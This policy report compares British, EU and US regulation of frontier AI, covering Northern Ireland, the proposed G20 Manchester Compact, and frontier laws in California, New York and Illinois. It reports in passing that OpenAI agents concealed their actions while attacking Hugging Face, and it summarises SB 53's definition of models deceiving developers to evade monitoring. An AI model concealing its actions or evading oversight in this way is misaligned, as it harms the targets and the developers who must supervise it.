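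Both situations arose with the AI Act. According to the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2025/800* (2025), six of the Act's articles applied automatically because they amended listed laws on products such as vehicles and marine equipment. In April 2025 the EU proposed adding most of the rest of the Act, but only so far as it sets conditions for selling products or affects their free movement. Irish Legal News' *UK government refuses to be drawn on applying EU AI Act* reports that, before the Joint Committee had discussed the plan, a British spokesperson said the Act's "substantive provisions" did not apply in Northern Ireland and could do so only with British agreement. In March 2026 Narayan told Parliament that the government was still assessing the proposal.

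Officials finished discussing the AI Act and the EU's Cyber Resilience Act in May and passed both to the Joint Committee, according to the UK Government's *Joint Statement following the meeting of the Specialised Committee* (2026). The Joint Committee met on 10 November. The UK government lists three committee decisions published with that meeting's joint statement, and two of them each add one new EU law to the annex. The list does not name the laws, but they are almost certainly the two that officials had passed to the committee. If so, Britain agreed to apply part of the AI Act in Northern Ireland three days before Bloomberg reported that it would not align with the Act.

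The two positions are compatible because the Northern Irish commitment is narrow. In a statement quoted in The News International's *EU AI rules to apply in Northern Ireland*, the government said the Act applies only where AI is "closely integrated with a tangible physical product", such as a smart speaker with a built-in voice assistant or a smartwatch that needs the manufacturer's app for health monitoring. According to UA.News' *Northern Ireland to apply separate EU AI rules*, which relays a BBC report, the Act does not cover online and downloadable tools, and their developers have no duties under it merely because people in Northern Ireland use them. The commitment therefore gives people in Northern Ireland no extra protection when they use a chatbot on a website.

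Hamish Falconer, a Cabinet Office minister, said that adding these rules would not create a new regulatory border between Northern Ireland and the rest of the United Kingdom. The Northern Ireland Assembly's *Inquiry into Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains that ministers normally need a vote with cross-community support in the Assembly before they agree to add a new EU law, but not if the law creates no such border. Falconer's claim is debatable, because a Birmingham company that sells smart speakers in Belfast may have to meet requirements that do not apply to its sales at home.

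The proposal will change little for many companies, however. The lawyer Barry Scannell called it "more symbolic than strictly necessary", since any Northern Irish business selling AI products in the EU has to comply anyway (quoted in Irish Legal News' *AI businesses in Northern Ireland facing tougher regulation than rest of UK*).

Further EU changes to AI rules may reach Northern Ireland through product law. In August 2026 an Assembly committee examined the Digital Omnibus, the EU law that had just amended the AI Act. Only its change to the machinery rules applied in Northern Ireland. That change requires the European Commission to add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI. The committee, which received no responses to its public survey, found that the change did not meet the conditions for using the Stormont Brake.

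### What British users gain and what they lack

The benefit that people in Britain get from the Act's frontier duties varies with the duty.

| EU duty or power | What it does for people in Britain |
|---|---|
| Testing a model and reducing its risks | Helps them if the company sells the same model, with the same safeguards, in Britain |
| Protecting the model from theft | Helps them as much as anyone in the EU, since criminals could use a stolen model anywhere |
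| Publishing a summary of training content | They can read it |
| Informing companies that build on the model | Helps British companies only if the developer also gives them the information |
| Reporting serious incidents | The AI Office receives the report, and AISI has no right to see it |
| Restricting or withdrawing a model | Covers the EU market only |

British users thus benefit most from work that a developer does once, and least when something goes wrong after release. If the AI Office found that a model gave dangerous help with cyberattacks and ordered its withdrawal from the EU market, the developer might withdraw it everywhere to protect its reputation, but could legally keep selling it in Britain. AISI could publish a warning but could not order the developer to fix the fault.

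Existing British regulators can act within their own fields. For example, the Information Commissioner's Office can investigate how a developer handles personal data, and the Competition and Markets Authority can investigate abuses of market power. Neither is responsible for deciding whether a model is too dangerous to sell because it could help someone build a weapon. The EU's AI Office has powers over such risks, but it answers to EU institutions and has no duty to act for people harmed in the UK.

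### The Council of Europe convention

Britain, the EU and the United States all signed the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law on 5 September 2024. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation that is separate from the EU and includes Britain among its 46 members, drew up the treaty.

Countries that join the convention must make sure public authorities' use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must also assess risks and give people a way to challenge violations of their rights. For private companies, each country can apply the convention's principles directly or choose other measures. Countries do not have to apply the convention to activities that protect their national security, and it excludes national defence and most research on systems not yet in use.

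The convention would therefore do little to close the gap on frontier AI. It sets no compute threshold, creates no regulator with power to fine developers, and gives no institute a right to test models. Much of AISI's work concerns national security or unreleased models, which the exemptions largely cover. Countries that sign the convention are not bound by it until they ratify it. It needs five ratifications to take effect, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. At the end of 2025, neither Britain, the EU nor the United States had ratified it.

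### Arguments for and against alignment

Alignment would let British businesses that sell in the EU follow one set of rules at home and abroad. It would also end some long arguments about what British law should be, and Menon, a political scientist, gives copyright as an example. The EU generally lets companies copy works to analyse text and data unless the owner has opted out. British law allows this only for non-commercial research, and ministers have spent years discussing a wider exception. Menon says the EU rule is "legible, and it is settled", though he does not claim that it is ideal. He argues that Britain too often drifts when it should decide whether to align or diverge.

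The rule was less settled than he suggests. Davé had noted a month earlier that members of the European Parliament wanted to change how AI developers pay for and disclose their use of copyrighted work, and called EU law too much of a "moveable target" for alignment. The Digital Omnibus raises the same difficulty. If Britain had aligned with the AI Act in 2024, it would have been preparing for duties on high-risk systems in August 2026 when the EU postponed them weeks before they were due.

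Britain would have had no vote on the original deadline or the delay. The Conservatives and Reform UK make this "rule-taker" objection to dynamic alignment in general, and it is especially strong for a technology that changes quickly. It applies less where a country can follow EU rules without promising to follow every later change. Parliament could copy the duties on frontier models as they stand and amend them when it wished.

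Opponents also argue that light regulation brings investment. A person briefed on the government's internal discussions told the Financial Times, as quoted by City AM, that Britain's "more laissez-faire approach is seen to have attracted investment". This person was describing a belief, and investors also care about electricity, planning permission and skilled staff. Julia Lopez, the Conservative shadow business secretary, said Brussels' bureaucracy was why the biggest technology companies of this century were not founded in the EU. The AI Act cannot be the cause, because it became law only in 2024. She may be right about EU regulation in general, but that is little guide to the cost of the frontier duties, which fall on a handful of very large companies that mostly comply with them already.

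The remaining argument, which the official gave Bloomberg, is the risk of American retaliation. British alignment would add little work for developers that already comply in the EU, but the Trump administration might still punish Britain for it, and losing access would quickly damage AISI. This is a serious reason for caution, but it applies to more than the EU AI Act, since Washington could object just as strongly to a British law that forced American companies to hand over models. If ministers accept the argument, they have the same reason to be cautious about the bill that Labour promised in 2024.

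A smaller step would avoid most of the other objections. Parliament could require any developer that sells a frontier model in Britain to send AISI the same safety reports and incident notices it sends the AI Office. Developers would have little extra to write, and Britain would not have to adopt the rest of the Act or any later EU amendment. AISI would still have no legal right to test a model, but it would learn about serious incidents without relying on developers' goodwill.

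## Britain's plan for a G20 agreement on AI

Two months before Britain ruled out alignment with the EU AI Act, Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed that the G20 agree on common rules for frontier AI during Britain's presidency in 2027. The G20's members are 19 countries, the EU and the African Union. Their leaders would adopt the agreement, which Burnham calls the Manchester Compact, at their summit in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027.

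### From the UN to the Liaison Committee

Burnham presented the idea at the UN on 22 September 2026, the day after the leaders of Finland and Norway launched their call there for controls on frontier models. According to ABC Color's *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU para proteger "infraestructuras críticas"* (2026), he offered Britain as an "honest broker" in a divided world and said elected governments should make the fundamental decisions about AI. His model was the response to the 2008 financial crisis, when small G20 working groups drew up principles for each country to implement.

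In the same speech he announced a partnership with the United States to use AI to defend critical infrastructure, as diena.lt's *Andy Burnhamas* reports. The partnership is in some tension with the role of honest broker, because China is also a G20 member. But Britain would have little to offer as a broker without American cooperation, since AISI gets most of the models it tests from American companies.

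Burnham made the plan more definite on 30 November, when he set out four "guardrails" for the Compact in his first appearance before the Liaison Committee, a group of parliamentary committee chairs. He also announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and admitted that he "had to be persuaded to appoint an AI minister in the Cabinet", according to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*. A Cabinet committee has no power over companies, but it can settle disagreements between ministers. This matters more now that several departments share the work of the technology department that Burnham abolished in July.

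AISI is to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, where the United States will hand the presidency to Britain. Burnham also offered AISI's expertise to other countries. This may be the most practical part of the plan, because few governments can test a frontier model themselves. The Prime Minister's Office said the Budget had provided £500 million for frontier AI testing, cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, but it did not give a separate figure for testing.

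Downing Street did not say whether the Compact would be legally binding. Darren Jones, a former Cabinet Office minister, had called in September for a multinational treaty on the safe development of superintelligence. The Cabinet Office responded by praising AISI's funding and resources, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee is taking evidence on how Britain could use its presidency to secure a global convention.

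### What AISI told the prime minister

Burnham based his warning to MPs largely on *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), a four-page letter from AISI's directors. The letter is about recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds more capable AI without human involvement. If that happened, the pace of progress would no longer depend on human researchers, and people might not understand the new systems well enough to correct them.

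The directors were confident that companies already use AI to build their next models, but called it "highly uncertain" how far this would go, including whether AI could ever do the work alone. In the passage Burnham read out, they concluded that they "believe, though remain highly uncertain" that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. They also wrote that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable evidence these will be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

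Burnham read out the caveats but was less cautious in his own remarks. He told MPs that the prospect of recursive self-improvement had come "a lot closer in recent months" and that the world was at a tipping point. The Straits Times attributed the first remark to AISI, but in the transcript Byrne published, it is Burnham's own comment on the letter. A tipping point implies a known threshold, and the passages he read out do not identify one. His case for an agreement does not depend on one, because governments have a good reason to want the next models tested if nobody can show that today's safety techniques will work on them.

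Burnham also pointed out that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* notes that he gave no breakdown, so it is hard to tell how much of the rise came from more attacks and how much from organisations getting better at recognising and reporting them.

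### The four guardrails and British law

Britain requires almost nothing of frontier developers that matches the guardrails.

| Guardrail | What British law required of frontier developers on 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in | No specific duty to keep a model under control or to be able to shut it down |
| Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly | No general duty, though data protection law requires reports of some breaches involving personal data |
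| Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks | No duty, and AISI tests models by agreement |
| AI is a force for good and stays out of the hands of bad actors | No general duty to vet users or limit a model's release, though some uses are crimes, such as making tools designed to produce images of child sexual abuse |

The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) similarly found that, for AI in general, British law "does not target those who actually create and shape the systems" and that developers are too free to pass liability on to the businesses that use their products.

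The first guardrail would be the hardest to turn into law, because nobody yet knows how to guarantee the result it describes. A statute could require a developer to test its shutdown procedures, or to stop training if a model evaded its controls. But Burnham asked for control "at every level", which leaves unclear what a developer would have to do.

Burnham was more specific about independent checks, telling MPs that the experts could be "potentially embedded within the AI labs". They might see how a company trains its models and uses them internally, which an evaluator who receives only the finished model cannot. Byrne, who chairs the business committee, pointed out that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence an evaluator had published about the company's use of AI to keep AI safe. He asked whether developers would accept the principles. Burnham replied that he had spoken to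 the leading companies and that even some of them thought governments needed to intervene, though it is easier for a company to say this than to let an outsider publish unwelcome findings.

Burnham had also told the UN that common standards should secure the "access" governments need to prepare for AI's risks. None of the four guardrails mentions access. A developer could satisfy the third guardrail by hiring a private American evaluator without giving AISI any right to see the model. The omission matters for Britain because the US government cut foreign users off from two models in June and reportedly asked companies to withhold others from AISI in September.

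Burnham told MPs that the fourth guardrail means developers should concentrate their models "in the hands of good actors". If he meant this literally, the Compact would restrict open models, which anyone can download. Some commentators want Britain to do nearly the opposite. Tom Ough of UnHerd, quoted by The Week, argued that Britain could catch up with the United States and China by building on open models and greatly expanding its data centres.

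### Asking for duties that Britain has not enacted

Other G20 members could reasonably ask why they should accept duties that Britain has not placed on developers at home. Britain would reply that most leading developers are based in the United States and China, where British law does not apply. An agreement that included the American government might stop a company from training a dangerous model in California.

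The reply is sound for training and for models that a company keeps in its home country. It is weaker for models sold in Britain, since the EU already regulates foreign companies that sell in its market. In ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, Stuart Harvey, who runs a software company, said that Britain should consider making transparency "a condition of operating here". The British market is smaller than the EU's, so the threat of exclusion would be weaker. But reporting an incident is a very small burden for a developer compared with leaving Britain, and the largest developers must already report serious incidents to the AI Office.

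Burnham's own model also weakens the reply. Under the 2008 method, each country implements the agreed principles itself, so an agreement in Manchester would not bind OpenAI or Google DeepMind until governments legislated. Britain would need something like the bill Labour promised in 2024. After the financial crisis, most G20 governments already had regulators with legal powers over banks. Gordon Brown, then prime minister, had also begun rescuing British banks with public money before the G20 leaders first met, so he could ask others to follow his example. Burnham has no frontier AI regulator and no comparable example to offer.

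Ministers have tended to put global agreement before domestic legislation. In July 2025 Twycross wrote that British legislation had to fit within a broader global approach and should "promote interoperability", meaning it should work smoothly with other countries' rules. This is a fair reason to delay writing detailed technical standards into law, because companies might otherwise have to meet two sets, but not to delay requiring incident reports, which any serious agreement would include. If every government waited for a global agreement before legislating, none would have shown beforehand that it would keep the promises it made there.

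Burnham accepted that the world could not delay action until the leaders' summit. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of the cyber tasks that models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. If that rate continued, models could complete tasks almost six times as long by the time of the summit as when Burnham addressed the committee.

Some developers say they want regulation sooner. On the day Burnham spoke to MPs, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged American lawmakers to require risk assessments and embedded evaluators, and to let the government halt the development of dangerous models. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that he also wanted a 60-to-90-day ban on using the latest models to train their successors. That addresses recursive self-improvement more directly than any of Burnham's guardrails. The same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman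 of OpenAI called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. These statements make it harder to argue that similar duties in Britain would drive developers away, although Amodei was asking for American law and the developers might still oppose a particular bill.

### What G20 members might accept

The biggest obstacle to the Compact is President Donald Trump. In September he posted that the only "guardrails" AI needs are a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*. The post predates Burnham's guardrails by more than two months, but it leaves little room for an international agreement. Burnham credited the word "guardrails" to Trump when he spoke to MPs, perhaps to make the plan easier to sell in Washington. Common standards would also need technical cooperation from CAISI, which the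 United States has renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

Congress may be more receptive. The Business Times reports that Democratic victories in the November midterm elections and public concern about AI have made safety legislation more likely. An American law could place duties like Burnham's on most leading developers even if Trump agreed to nothing in Manchester, but it might not give AISI access to their models.

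The G20 can adopt a text without the United States. Its leaders did so in Johannesburg in November 2025, although the United States boycotted the summit and Argentina left the negotiations shortly before the end (Mohan, 2025, *India's message clear, trade should be trusted*). The White House accused South Africa of weaponising its G20 presidency. Countries that agree on climate policy without the United States can still cut their own emissions, but a compact on frontier AI without it would leave out the government with the most power over OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

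At the same summit, India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, proposed a global AI compact of his own, with human oversight and a ban on using AI for deepfakes, crime and terrorism. He wanted important AI systems to be "auditable", so India may well support independent checks. But he favoured open-source technology over "exclusive" models, which conflicts with Burnham's wish to keep powerful models in trusted hands. Chinese developers release many of their models openly, so China has a commercial reason to object to the same guardrail, even though it signed the Bletchley and Paris declarations.

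The EU would have the least to change, because the AI Act already requires the providers of the most capable models to evaluate them and report serious incidents. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen also signed the Finnish and Norwegian call for mandatory testing. EU negotiators could propose their existing rules as the basis for the Compact, which would be awkward for the British government because it has just refused to align with those rules.

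Earlier G20 texts on AI give some grounds for optimism. Turobov (2025), in *The G20's Quiet Rebuttal to the AI Arms Race*, describes an analysis of 71 official documents from 2016 to 2024 that found no language of race or rivalry in their passages on AI. He concludes that the group has deliberately kept AI governance apart from its members' other disputes. But those documents required little of members, and the best known, the G20 AI Principles of 2019, were non-binding. Members that were willing to endorse "human-centred" AI may still not let outsiders inspect their leading companies.

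### Canada, Norway and a possible third group

If the United States stays out, Britain could try to lead a smaller group of countries outside the American camp and the EU. Canada is the most obvious partner. *The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance* (Shamir and Khullar, 2025) reports that a bilateral deal in June 2025 included a partnership between the two countries' AI institutes and a memorandum with the Canadian developer Cohere. The October 2026 renewal includes information sharing and possible joint evaluations, which could improve both countries' testing but place no duty on developers.

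Norway shares many of Burnham's aims but is not a G20 member, so it could attend the Manchester summit only as a guest. Canada and Norway both backed the September call and the Paris Call of November, neither of which Britain signed, so they have formally agreed more with each other than either has with Britain.

A real third group would need common rules, such as an agreement that no frontier model would go on sale in any member country until one of the members' institutes had tested it. Britain, Canada and Norway together have about 116 million people, roughly a quarter of the EU's population, so a developer would find it harder to ignore all three than to ignore Britain alone. So far there are only separate statements of intent to share information and explore joint tests, which fall well short of common rules.

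## Whether "the West" acts as one on frontier AI

Britain, the EU and the United States disagree about whether to regulate frontier AI developers at all, and several American states disagree with their own federal government. Writers on AI policy still often treat the three as one actor, "the West", usually in contrast with China. If they were right, Britain's differences with Brussels would be a minor disagreement among allies.

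### The case for a single West

Dario Amodei of Anthropic gave one of the best-known versions of the argument in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He proposed an "entente" of democracies that would secure its own supply of chips, build powerful AI quickly and keep chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries. Some scholars divide the world similarly for a different purpose. In 2020 Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues studied what hinders cooperation on AI ethics between Europe and North America on one side and East Asia on the other. They argued that people often underestimate how much of the difficulty comes from misunderstanding rather than real disagreement.

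Anu Bradford's *Digital Empires* (2023) distinguishes an American model of regulation led by markets, a Chinese one led by the state and a European one based on individual rights. Britain since Brexit falls somewhere between the American and European models.

The best argument that the West acts as one is that its governments work together. Britain, the United States and 23 of the EU's 27 members belong to NATO. Britain and the United States also share intelligence with Canada, Australia and New Zealand through the Five Eyes alliance. In October 2023 the G7 countries and the EU agreed on a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. AISI and its American counterpart have tested models together, and in November 2024 they joined the EU and others in a network of testing institutes. The United States, the Netherlands and Japan all restrict sales to China of machines for making advanced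 chips. Most leading developers are American, so a change in safety practice at OpenAI or Anthropic can reach users in London, Paris and Chicago at the same time.

Western governments have cooperated substantially on frontier AI, but the countries involved vary from one arrangement to another. Japan takes part in the G7, the chip restrictions and the testing network, and the network also includes Singapore and Kenya. The concentration of developers in the United States is the weakest part of the case that the West acts as one, because it makes the other governments dependent without giving them a say. When the United States shut off two Anthropic models in June 2026, it made no exception for citizens of allied countries.

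### Frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois

Three American states have passed binding laws for frontier developers. California's, SB 53, matters most because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are all headquartered there. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025).

SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same general threshold as in President Biden's withdrawn order. A model trained with 1.2 × 10^25 operations, which the EU presumes to pose systemic risk, would need more than eight times as much training to come under the Californian law. Most of the duties fall on "large" frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) requires them to:

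- publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and follow it;
- publish a summary of their risk assessments no later than a new model's release, including how far outside evaluators took part;
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months;
- report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

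A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The definition of a reportable incident is also narrow. Losing control of a model counts if it causes death or injury. Otherwise, the model must have deceived its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count. OpenAI's agents tried to conceal their actions when they attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, so OpenAI may have had to report the attack. However, its lawyers could have argued that it fell outside the definition.

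The duty to follow a published framework gives legal force to a promise that companies made at the Seoul summit. A developer that breaks its own framework can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million. The developer still chooses its own risk thresholds, as it does under the EU's Code of Practice.

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 19 December 2025, after negotiating amendments that lawmakers passed the following year. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to disclose an incident, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. It also requires large developers to publish and follow a framework. The text published by the New York State Senate makes an office in the state's Department of Financial Services responsible for implementing the law.

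Illinois has gone furthest. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, making it the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). From 1 January 2027, large developers must file a disclosure statement to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. Developers must also report critical incidents within 72 hours. From 1 January 2028, large developers must publish a framework and hire an auditor every year.

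Illinois's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, includes rules meant to keep auditors independent. An auditor and a developer cannot have a financial interest in each other, and the developer cannot make payment depend on the findings. The auditor can see unredacted documents, and the developer must publish a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. However, the auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law and does not have to test the model.

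The law firm Cooley groups the laws in California and New York with parts of the EU AI Act because all of them require developers to assess risks and disclose how they manage them (*Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation*, 2026). The comparison works for transparency and incident reporting but not for enforcement. Neither California nor Illinois can demand a model for testing or order a dangerous one off the market. Illinois caps penalties at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, far less than the Commission could fine a large developer under the AI Act.

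The state laws still have effects well beyond the states' borders. *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, from the law firm Crowell & Moring, argues that the three states have "effectively created a national compliance standard" and notes that OpenAI endorsed the Illinois law. People in Britain can read the frameworks and risk summaries that California makes developers publish, although no British law requires their publication.

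### The White House accord and federal action against state law

The US federal government has relied on promises instead. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

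Each company agreed to monitor what its models can do during training and use, and to stop them from getting into computer systems in unintended ways. An internal team is to check that these controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator is to check them again, and an independent board committee is to make sure the company fixes any problems. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord doesn't create a common government-appointed auditor or set a single testing method. The companies will meet regularly to agree on standards themselves.

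The accord calls for outside checks sooner than Illinois does, since the state's audits do not begin until 2028. But companies face no fine for ignoring the accord, and it gives outsiders no right to read the evaluator's report.

Outsiders know even less about how the government reviews new models before release. *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (Defense One, 2026) reports that an earlier draft of Trump's June 2026 order asked for 90 days of early access, three times as long as in the final version. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google praised the order. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump to release the framework for these reviews and to develop it transparently.

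The Trump administration has asked companies for voluntary measures while trying to stop states from imposing compulsory ones. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). That December Trump signed Executive Order 14365, directing the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money.

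The administration had its clearest success against a frontier bill in Utah, where Doug Fiefia, a Republican lawmaker, had proposed duties similar to California's. In February 2026 the White House told the leader of the state senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill had passed a state House committee without dissent but died in the Senate. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Fiefia plans to bring it back in the next session.

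None of these federal measures is a statute that overrides state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) quotes the privacy lawyer Alan Butler as arguing that the president has no authority to "eliminate" state laws. Congress could override them, and California's law gives way to any federal law that does so.

A federal override would not necessarily mean weaker rules. In June 2026 two members of Congress, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, published a draft that would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years. It would also have required large frontier developers to hire licensed auditors every six months, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Developers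 would have faced far stricter rules than in Britain. CAISI would have received $300 million over three years, about ten times its present annual budget.

In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, which would have barred states from placing new duties on developers covering risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. On 19 November, Trahan published an outline of a revised version that would let stricter state laws stand. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, and Trahan may proceed without Obernolte, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Trump could still veto the bill.

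### Britain, the EU, Washington and the states compared

The comparison below uses the four yardsticks of binding duties, testing capacity, international commitments and dependence, as of 4 December 2026.

| | Binding duties on frontier developers | State testing capacity | International commitments | Dependence on others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | None specific to frontier AI | AISI, with about £66 million a year and access by agreement | Signed Bletchley and Seoul but not Paris; in NATO and Five Eyes | High, since most of the models AISI tests are American |
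| EU | AI Act duties, which the Commission can enforce | AI Office can demand access but has little public record of testing | Signed Bletchley, Seoul and Paris; 23 members in NATO | High, though a large market gives it leverage |
| US federal government | None; relies on the accord and voluntary reviews | CAISI, with about $10 million a year and access by agreement | Signed Bletchley and Seoul but not Paris; in NATO and Five Eyes | Low for models, but advanced chips come largely from Taiwan |
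| California, New York and Illinois | California's in force; the others start in January 2027 | No testing institute; Illinois will use private auditors | Cannot make treaties | Congress can override their laws |

The EU and the three states take a similar approach to binding duties, while Britain is closer to the Trump administration. Neither the UK nor the US federal government requires developers to publish a safety framework or report serious AI incidents. British ministers have not imposed these duties but say they may legislate, whereas the White House has opposed state laws.

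Governments group differently by their capacity to test models. Britain and the US federal government have specialist institutes, the EU has the legal power to access models, and US states have neither. California is close to the EU on transparency, but unlike the EU's AI Office, it cannot examine models itself.

The US government can do more than CAISI's small budget suggests. CAISI's agreements with developers cover unclassified evaluations, according to National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*, so its budget may not include classified work elsewhere in the government. Washington can also ask to see a new model before AISI does, as it reportedly did in September.

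Britain has closer security ties with the US than with the EU, because no EU country belongs to Five Eyes. But Britain and the EU both rely on models that the US government can withhold, as it did in June, and neither could have replaced Anthropic's latest models with equally capable ones of its own.

### Testing the claim that the West moved from safety to competition

A common claim is that "the West moved from safety to competition after 2024". The evidence for it includes President Trump's withdrawal of President Biden's reporting requirement, Vice President Vance's speech in Paris and the renaming of the British institute, which all happened within four weeks in early 2025. A better test is to compare what each government required of developers, and what it did to test their models, at the end of 2024 and in December 2026.

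The claim best fits the US federal government, which had a compulsory reporting requirement at the end of 2024 and has not replaced it. But "competition" does not fully describe American policy in 2026. In May, after the release of Mythos Preview to a small group, Trump's economic adviser Kevin Hassett compared a possible government review of new models to the approval of medicines. The White House chose voluntary reviews instead. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) presents the June order and a national security memorandum issued four days later as a turn towards caution. The order, reproduced in AGORA's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security*, still refers to "global AI dominance". The administration seems to have decided that some safety work helps it to compete, because powerful models could also be used against American computer systems.

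Britain's legislative record on frontier AI suggests a retreat, but its testing programme suggests the opposite. Ministers put growth ahead of the promised frontier AI bill, though Britain had no binding duties to abandon. The AI Security Institute (AISI) continued its research on loss of control and tested more models, and by November 2026 the prime minister was calling for international guardrails.

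The EU moved in the other direction on frontier AI. Its duties on developers did not yet apply at the end of 2024, but by December 2026 the Commission could enforce them. However, the EU postponed its rules on high-risk uses, partly to ease the burden on business. The claim is therefore partly true of the AI Act as a whole, but false of its frontier duties.

The claim is plainly false of the three states, none of which had a frontier law at the end of 2024. Newsom had vetoed a stricter Californian bill, SB 1047, that September. California settled for a narrower successor, SB 53, but this was still more than it had before. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* describes how SB 53's sponsor built on an expert report that emphasised transparency. According to the Daily Herald, Pritzker said he signed the Illinois law because Congress and the president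 had been "unwilling" to pass something similar. He was reacting against federal policy, so a claim about "the West" that includes Illinois leaves out the disagreement that produced its law.

Colorado is a partial exception among the states. In May 2026, after xAI and the US Justice Department had sued over its broad AI law, the state replaced it with a weaker one based on giving people notice. The original law dealt mainly with high-risk uses of AI, as did the duties the EU postponed. The EU kept its duties on frontier AI, however, and other states added new ones.

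Of the four rows in the comparison, only the US federal government had fewer binding duties in December 2026 than two years earlier. The claim describes the White House in 2025 and the British government's change of tone that year reasonably well, but it does not describe a shift across the West.

### Where the label still helps

The term "the West" is more useful in discussions of export controls. China needs foreign machines to make the most advanced chips, and American restrictions would achieve less if the Netherlands, home of the equipment maker ASML, did not also restrict sales. Even here, the term has to include Japan, and the allies do not all have equal standing. A rule the Biden administration issued in January 2025 would have given Britain and ten EU countries the easiest access to American AI chips, while limiting access for the other 17 EU members. The Trump administration withdrew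 the rule that May.

The US position is also unstable. In December 2025 Washington agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. Lau and colleagues report that by 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of almost 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to buyers in China, although none had shipped. Members of both parties in Congress want much tighter limits. A claim such as "the West is keeping advanced chips from China" therefore needs to specify the date and the chip.

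Allies also often act together on intelligence sharing. Britain and the United States could quickly share a warning about a stolen model or an AI-assisted attack through channels that long predate frontier AI. But the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, to which both belong, has no EU members, so a claim about intelligence sharing should name the alliance rather than "the West".

The label "the West" is least useful for regulation. If a Californian developer that sells its models worldwide has a serious AI incident, it may have to report the incident to California and EU authorities, but it has no general duty to report it to the UK government or the US federal government.
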